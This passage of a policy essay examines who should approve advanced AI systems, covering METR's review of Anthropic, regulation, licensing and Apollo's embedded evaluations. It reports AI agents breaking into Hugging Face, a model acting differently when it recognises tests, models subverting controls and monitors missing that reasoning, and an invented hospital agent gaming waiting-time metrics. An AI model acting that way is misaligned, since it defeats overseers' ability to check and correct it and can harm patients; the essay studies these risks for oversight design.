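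METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with the private one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up that fell short of doubling the pace of its research. In the private version, its best estimate was just under a twofold speed-up, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With so much uncertainty, an estimate just under two can't show that the true figure is under two. Anthropic therefore gave the public a firmer statement than the evidence supported, which only a reviewer with access to both versions could have noticed.

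METR had disagreed with the company before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the same subject didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

Anthropic kept some control over what METR could investigate. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. An outside check would have been especially useful here, because a company can easily promise to give safety more resources and nobody else can see whether it does.

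### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that redactions had affected them, and list in general terms what it couldn't describe, including estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving. Readers still have to trust METR on much of the argument.

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has some merit, because if the danger is that AI development is speeding up, publishing instructions for speeding it up would make things worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

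On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic to provide the complete text of METR's safety report by 4 December or justify each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*. Pip White, who runs Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make them hard for others to verify, but said the material was too sensitive to share.

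Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter of the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a committee that can read it in private. That seems right in principle. FDA reviewers routinely read manufacturers' trade secrets, which the law forbids them to pass on. But a parliamentary committee is more likely to leak than a regulator, and its members would need expert help to interpret data about training. A government body with technical staff would be a better recipient.

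Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models, but companies still decide for themselves whether to submit them. On 3 December, a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)). Three months earlier, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) had reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. Before a hearing in October, Byrne's committee suggested asking companies whether they should be allowed to decide if a model needs independent testing.

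### Doubts about METR's independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. According to Gyges, an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to give up the audit.

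In the November assessment, METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

METR's finances are less worrying than those of Europe's medical device certifiers, because METR takes no fee for this work. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It has also publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once, which a reviewer under the company's control would be unlikely to do. Gyges's complaint about authority is harder to answer, because even a fully independent METR would depend on access that Anthropic grants and can narrow, as it did over the check on computing power.

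Even if METR had legal powers, it would still have a measurement problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because it was trained to pass such tests. Financial auditors can apply standards that their profession has debated for decades, whereas AI evaluators mostly have to ask readers to trust their judgement. Redacting evidence is therefore a bigger loss here than in a financial audit, because other researchers can't examine the reasoning and improve on it.

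### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI insists the firings "were not about safety concerns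 or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation's findings. A company has to be able to punish leaks, and an honest safety researcher can still break a reasonable rule. But employees who watched this happen may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything their managers haven't cleared. At Boeing, employees who knew about a worrying simulator test never told the regulator. OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo makes similar silence more likely.

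### What governments require

In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before those standards exist. OpenAI presents its four embedded evaluators as part of keeping these commitments.

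A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the American government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

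The FDA publishes what a manufacturer has to show and, usually, a summary of why it approved a device. But the administration has refused to release information about its AI framework, so a company can't know in advance what would satisfy the officials, and the public can't know what the officials checked.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require approval before release either. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or order the model off the market.

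California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The framework is legally binding, but the company writes it and can change it if it publishes its reasons.

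Most of this control works after the fact, as it does for self-driving software in ordinary American cars. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the chair of another parliamentary committee asks the British government whether voluntary commitments are still enough after that incident.

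### Who is missing

Affected laypeople have no say in any of these decisions. Companies have surveyed the public about how models should behave, but nobody asks a sample of the public, or anyone acting for it, whether a particular model's remaining risk is acceptable. The people most exposed may not be customers, just as Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. Byrne's committee came closest to representing them, but it couldn't get the evidence.

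Formal methods specialists also have no set role, although they can prove properties of the software that confines a model. Operators appear mainly as a source of information.

| Group | Part in approving an advanced AI system | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Write risk assessments; advise executives; examine the company as embedded evaluators | Verify and advise; at Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer shares the decision |
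| Formal methods specialists | May supply proofs about surrounding software, though none of the three frameworks requires them | None of their own |
| Operators | Employees who use the models answer surveys and interviews and can report concerns | Advise |
| Affected laypeople | No part in decisions about particular models | None |

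## How should approval of advanced AI be divided?

Most reform proposals still rely on the developer for evidence, but they disagree about who should approve a system and who should pay if the approval was a mistake.

### The developer signs and outsiders check

The smallest change would leave the decision with the company but make one person answer for it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each developer name a senior employee who is formally accountable for responding to outside reviewers. The reviewers would work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company would then have to state publicly which recommendations it will adopt and how. If it left a serious problem unsolved, the reviewers could take the problem to the board and eventually to a government body.

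The best argument for this plan is that companies can start without waiting for a new law. Reviewers who already work inside a company can also investigate faster when something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days on site. According to Charnock and colleagues, they couldn't query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

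The plan relies almost entirely on domain experts. Since they would have no veto, it works only if the company acts on their warnings.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a stricter version, in which the law would require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests. A developer might assume that it has thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that the test tasks resemble the real danger, and that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many such assumptions, and they want development to halt when the justification is inadequate. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas today a company can usually proceed unless someone shows that it shouldn't.

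### A public licence

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body later that year.

A public authority can refuse permission, which an invited reviewer can't. It can also bind every company, so a cautious developer doesn't lose customers to a careless one by waiting for a review. And it can read trade secrets without publishing them, as the FDA does. To do the job well, it would need staff who can challenge the developer's engineers, and published criteria so that companies know what they have to show. It would rely on domain experts employed by the state, and the public would have some influence through elections.

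The authority would also have to decide what it is licensing. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) argues for a separate licence for each use in each country, because a model that is acceptable in a warehouse may not be acceptable in a hospital. Each system would get five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. Every score would have to reach a minimum, so excellent accuracy couldn't make up for the lack of an off switch. For dangerous uses, even the low end of each score's margin of error would have to reach the minimum. The authority would approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. An approved system would get a digital certificate with an expiry date. An insurer or a hospital's computers could check the certificate automatically, and the authority could revoke it.

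As written, Saparning's formula requires a high score for risk, so presumably a higher score means less risk. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure alignment as precisely as a score of 71 would suggest. The conditions, expiry date and revocation are still worth having, and they would work just as well without the scores.

### Private certifiers and insurers

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets. The government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them, and every AI developer would have to hire one. Private firms can pay engineers more than most ministries can, and can change their methods without waiting for a legislature. Illinois has moved towards private checking with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year. The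 auditor checks whether developers comply with the law but doesn't approve models.

Certifiers who depend on developers for fees may become lenient, as critics say of Europe's medical device certifiers. Insurance could counteract this, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents loses money if it approves a bad system. Nineteenth-century insurers sent inspectors to examine steam boilers for this reason. GovAI, the research organisation where several of Charnock's co-authors work, published a paper in July 2026 arguing that insurance for AI agents will need shared industry infrastructure to price risks that change quickly.

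Insurance works less well for catastrophes. Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its insurance pays out at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million, so its financial incentive to reduce the risk reflects only 1 per cent of the expected damage. A government could demand more cover, but no insurer could pay for the worst disasters that people fear from AI. This proposal therefore suits a delivery robot much better than the most powerful models. It also relies on domain experts, including people who price risks from accident records, and new systems have few such records.

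### The public sets the limits

Google DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms count as severe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* quotes this and argues that, until society decides, DeepMind still has to specify the scale of harm its safety case covers.

Under the fourth proposal, the public would answer DeepMind's question through parliament, a citizens' assembly or both, naming outcomes that no benefit can justify. Specialists would then check that each system stays within those limits. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures similarly called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Britain has already done something like this for self-driving cars by writing the standard of a careful and competent driver into law.

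This is the only proposal that gives laypeople a central part. Its main advantage is that they would settle questions of value, while experts and formal methods specialists would settle questions of fact. The difficult step is turning a limit into a test. A citizens' assembly might decide that AI must never deceive patients, but a tester then has to know whether a falsely cheerful message before an operation counts as deception. If specialists decide this alone, they can weaken the limit without anyone noticing, so the assembly should see the finished tests and be able to reject them.

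Whether a system is safe is too large a question for any single reviewer. Two designs from research on robots and other autonomous systems divide it into smaller questions.

### Certifying layer by layer

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer handles fast responses to the surroundings, such as braking when the car in front slows down. The rules layer applies explicit rules, such as stopping at a red light. When the rules conflict or don't fit the situation, the principles layer selects an action by weighing more general aims, such as protecting life.

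Suppose a driverless car is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind it and can't get past. The reactions layer keeps the car from hitting anything. The rules layer requires it to stay behind the line. The principles layer determines whether it may creep over the line to make room.

Reviewers need different evidence for each layer. Engineers can test reactions on a track. Formal methods specialists can often prove that the software follows a rule, because they can write the rule down exactly. But before anyone can check the principles, somebody has to decide which aims take priority, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. Fisher and colleagues mention that German law, when they wrote, didn't allow a driver to break the speed limit even to save a life, on the grounds that rescuing one person doesn't justify endangering another. Another country might decide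 differently, and the same car would need different principles there.

The layers also help investigators find out what went wrong. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it calculates that speeding is the best way to avoid a crash. Both cars break the same law, but the first needs a correct map, while the second may need different principles or none at all.

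This design works best if engineers build the layers separately, so that reviewers can examine each one. In a large AI model, a single network may produce the reaction, apply the rule and weigh the principles, and nobody can separate these for inspection. A company can still put the rules in a separate program around the model, like the one that could enforce a car's following distance. Somebody also has to review the whole system, because it can fail even when every layer works as designed, as with the train door that opened beyond the end of the platform.

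### Widening permission in stages

A regulator can also start with a narrow permission and extend it as evidence accumulates. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that regulators approve particular combinations of use and setting, and keep revising the list. It compares this with drug trials, in which a few closely watched patients take a new medicine before the public can.

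Their example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its radio connection. The drone may then hit a delivery robot on the ground below. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the drone loses its connection more often in a city than in a suburb.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each flight crosses 20 blocks, and that the drone loses its connection once in 1,000 blocks in the suburb and once in 50 in the city. Each lost connection forces a landing, so the drone averages 0.02 forced landings per flight in the suburb and 0.4 in the city. If one forced landing in 100 hits a robot, there will be a collision about once in 5,000 suburban flights and once in 250 city flights. A regulator that tolerates one collision in 1,000 flights would approve flights in the suburb but not in the city. Bakirtzis and colleagues also consider letting the drone land only on roofs, which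 might make city flights acceptable.

They divide the testing into three stages:

1. In early-phase testing, engineers work in a laboratory or another controlled place. They check that the parts work together and build a model of how the system behaves in different settings.
2. In transitional testing, they try the system in realistic conditions under close control. They deliberately put it in difficult situations to find out where it fails.
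3. In confirmatory testing, the system does its real job within the approved limits while people watch it closely. This stage can reveal that the system works as designed but that its users wanted something else. The supervision decreases as evidence accumulates.

A system can also go back a stage. If drones start losing their connections in the suburb, the regulator can withdraw permission to fly there and the engineers can return to the laboratory.

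Staging limits how much harm an early mistake can do. But once thousands of people depend on a service, restricting it means taking something away from them, which is politically much harder than refusing to extend it. The regulator should therefore decide in advance what would lead it to narrow the permission. Residents of the first test area also bear the greatest uncertainty, so a company shouldn't be free to choose a poor district merely because its residents are less likely to complain.

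The evidence about an AI system may also come from a version that has since been replaced. A drone with a new radio is still much the same drone, but a newly trained model may have abilities that the old one lacked. Months of good behaviour by the old model are then only weak evidence about the new one.

### Testing a developer's claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) bases its design on specific safety claims, which the developer makes and outsiders try to verify or falsify. This gives reviewers a clearer job than asking whether a model seems safe. It also commits the developer to claims that can turn out to be false.

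The principles deal only with scheming, the danger that DeepMind's safety case addressed. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. All four concern "subversion", meaning a model's attempt to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors.

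The first claim is that training did not reward subversion. Reviewers could look for training exercises in which a model earned a higher score by switching off a check. They would need to see much more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* describes a "training-run assessment" that covers intermediate versions, reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs.

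The second claim is that strong tests give no sign that the model tends towards subversion. The third is that the model never attempted subversion while the company's staff were using it. To check this, reviewers need to search complete records of what the model did.

The fourth claim is that the developer would detect the reasoning behind a subversion attempt. Reviewers could check this by training a model to attempt subversion and counting how often the developer's monitors detect its reasoning.

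The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model has tried to undermine its controls three times. If the monitors have a 90 per cent chance of catching each attempt, the chance that they miss all three is 0.1 per cent, so a clean record would be reassuring. If they have only a 20 per cent chance, they would miss all three about half the time, and a clean record would mean very little.

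No search can fully prove the third claim, though a single confirmed attempt would disprove it, so reviewers should publish how hard they looked as well as what they found. Apollo Research is examining all four areas in its pilot at OpenAI, so there should soon be some evidence of how well the approach works.

Even if all four claims were true, a criminal could still misuse the model, or it could make a disastrous mistake while trying to help. A developer would need other claims and other reviewers to address those dangers. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they have little influence on the company's decisions.

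### An invented example: the hospital's scheduling agent

In an invented example, an AI agent maintains the software that a hospital uses to book operations, scans and clinic appointments. It writes about 60 changes a week, and a hospital engineer approves each one before it is installed. The engineers have rejected only two changes in three months, and the agent cites this record in a request to install its changes without human approval.

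The rejection rate is weak evidence, because the engineers may have stopped reading the requests closely, as users of Claude Code did. The hospital therefore treats the request as an application for a new operating envelope and divides the work:

| Task | Who does it | Evidence they need | What makes this part lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the unacceptable outcomes | 24 patients, half chosen at random and half from groups with particular needs; the hospital's board adopts their list | Plain accounts of past booking failures and of what the agent could change | The hospital adds a new service, or two years pass |
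| List the hazards | Doctors, booking clerks, a safety engineer and an outside AI specialist | Incident reports, a map of connected systems, and the developer's test results | Somebody discovers a serious hazard that is not on the list |
| Prove the limits | A formal methods specialist | The code that controls installation, and proof from the IT department that the agent has no other way in | Anyone alters that code or the agent's access |
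| Run the trial | Booking clerks and hospital engineers | Copies of real bookings, deliberately faulty changes, and a pass mark set beforehand | The developer supplies a new model |
| Accept the remaining risk | The medical director | The other groups' findings, with any unresolved objections | 90 days pass, or any other part lapses |
| Revoke permission | Any clerk on duty can pause the agent; the medical director or the health regulator can revoke its permission | A specific concern for a pause; an incident or missing evidence for revocation | The stop control fails its monthly test, which also suspends the agent |

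The patients won't accept an agent that delays an urgent patient without a doctor's agreement, gives worse appointments to people without smartphones, or moves an appointment in a way that nobody can later explain. A programmer might not have thought of the second problem, but some of these patients book by telephone.

The hazard team looks for ways a sensible change could cause harm. For example, the agent might shorten the gaps between operations to reduce waiting times, and the surgeons would run out of sterile instruments. The doctors know how long sterilisation takes, but the booking software doesn't contain this information.

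The hospital puts a small program, called a gate, between the agent and the live booking system. The formal methods specialist proves that the gate rejects any change to the agent's permissions, its activity records or the code that handles urgent referrals. The proof assumes that every change has to pass through the gate.

In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe how to check that assumption by listing everyone who could cause an action by any route, including software updates, replaced passwords and emergency overrides. They work for a company that sells security technology, and they apply the method to the company's own design. An action in that design normally requires five separately controlled parts to work together, but only three if somebody can replace a digital certificate. The hospital uses the same method and finds that the agent's developer also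 runs the update service for the gate, the program that restrains the agent. The developer could therefore change both, so the hospital takes over the gate's updates before the trial begins.

For the first six weeks, the agent's changes run only on a copy of the booking system. In the fourth week, the agent shortens the reminder messages to fit on a phone screen and removes the line that tells patients not to eat before an operation. A clerk who answers patients' calls notices the line is missing. In the real system, patients would have arrived after breakfast, and surgeons would have had to cancel their operations or risk the patients choking under anaesthetic.

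The hazard team had classed wording changes as the safest kind, so the gate correctly let this one through. After the discovery, the hazard list is no longer valid. The team reviews the reminders again and puts all medical instructions behind the gate, and the specialist repeats the proof.

The medical director then allows the agent to change page layouts and rearrange routine appointments in two outpatient clinics for 90 days. The engineers must be able to reverse any change within five minutes, and a person must still approve everything else. If the results are good, the director can add more clinics, but the agent still may not change urgent referrals on its own.

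### Does anybody answer for the decision?

With so many people involved, each can blame the others when something goes wrong, so the hospital has them sign different statements. The specialist signs that the gate blocks certain changes, and the IT department signs that the agent has no other way in. If the agent delays an urgent scan, investigators can find out which statement was false. If every statement was true and the medical director knew about and accepted the risk of that harm, the director is responsible for it.

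This is a good reply as long as the director reads the evidence and has time to question it. A busy director might sign without reading, as the Nimrod's independent adviser did. The hospital could make that harder by requiring a short written answer to each unresolved objection. It should also refuse a contract that frees the developer from liability for false claims about the agent, since the director cannot check all of them.

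### Can reviewers keep up?

Suppose the developer releases a new model every nine weeks, and the agent makes 540 changes in that time. Even if none of them harms anybody, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of harmful changes is below about one in 180. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 harmless changes, which would take nearly a year. Each version of the agent would be replaced before its own record could justify a broad permission.

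The hospital can still manage by keeping the old model until the new one has passed the trial. The proof about the gate remains valid because the gate hasn't changed. If the developer stops supporting the old model too soon, the engineers can go back to approving changes themselves.

An AI company can't protect itself so easily, because its staff start using a new model long before release. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case lasted nearly as long as DeepMind expected the case to remain valid. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment partly for this reason. Reviewers who already know the company's systems can work faster because they need to examine only what has changed. *Lessons from External Review* also recommends that a safety case state what behaviour would make it invalid, so that anyone who sees that behaviour can report it without waiting for a full review.

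These are useful improvements, but continuous reviewers can still fall behind if the company doesn't have to wait for them. The objection therefore still applies to current practice at AI companies. It would be much weaker if companies lost permission for risky internal uses with each new model and regained it only after a review. Companies would then have a good reason to pay for faster reviews, but also a reason to press for shallower ones.

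### Can reviewers be independent?

The hospital's outside AI specialist can see how the developer trained and tested the agent only if the developer cooperates. The developer could withdraw that access after an unfavourable report.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out how to protect reviewers at AI companies. AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or have other significant business with them. Payment must not depend on the findings. Reviewers should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, direct contact with the board, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Companies should also invite several organisations to evaluate them and let those organisations publish their disagreements.

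Some of the letter's signatories run organisations that could be hired for this work, so they have both relevant experience and an interest in the result. Their conditions would prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest. But a fixed fee would still be allowed, and a reviewer who receives one may want another contract next year. The signatories ask for funding that would continue after an unwelcome report, but don't specify who should provide it. A public body could collect a levy from all developers, then choose and pay the reviewers itself.

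Making reviewers financially independent of developers is easier than guaranteeing them access to the systems they review. A large health service could refuse to buy an agent whose developer won't admit reviewers, but a small hospital has little bargaining power, and the public has none over a model that a company uses only internally. Only a legal right of access would stop reviewers from depending on the companies they review.

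### What if the system behaves differently when tested?

A capable model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research gives this as one reason testing the finished model isn't enough. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists a case from February 2026 in which Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In early tests, the model had often written in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, so Apollo thought good behaviour would reveal little about how it acted at other times.

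Apollo was right to withhold a verdict. A reviewer who has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" may call a system safe on weak evidence. So an approval process should accept "we can't tell" as an answer and treat it as a reason not to expand what the system is allowed to do.

The hospital has a partial defence, because the gate blocks forbidden changes whatever the agent's reasons for making them. The engineers can also compare the agent's behaviour in the trial and in the two clinics. But the agent could still do harm without breaking any rule the gate enforces. For example, it might reduce the average waiting time by repeatedly moving the appointments of the patients who complain least. The hospital could catch this by comparing waiting times for different groups of patients every month, and the damage would be limited because the agent controls only routine appointments.

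Those defences work because the permission is narrow. They would be much weaker for an AI system that runs its developer's research, since nobody can list in advance every change to an experiment that might weaken a future model's safeguards. Apollo's four claims address this case, but the evidence for them depends partly on the model writing down reasoning that people can follow. A model that reasons without a readable record could pass the tests and leave little for the monitors to find.

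This is the hardest of the four objections to answer, and it still stands for broad permissions. Researchers don't yet have a dependable way to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test, and better contracts, more reviewers and a legal right of access would not give them one. Until they have one, good test results alone should not be enough to let an AI system take actions that people can't quickly reverse.
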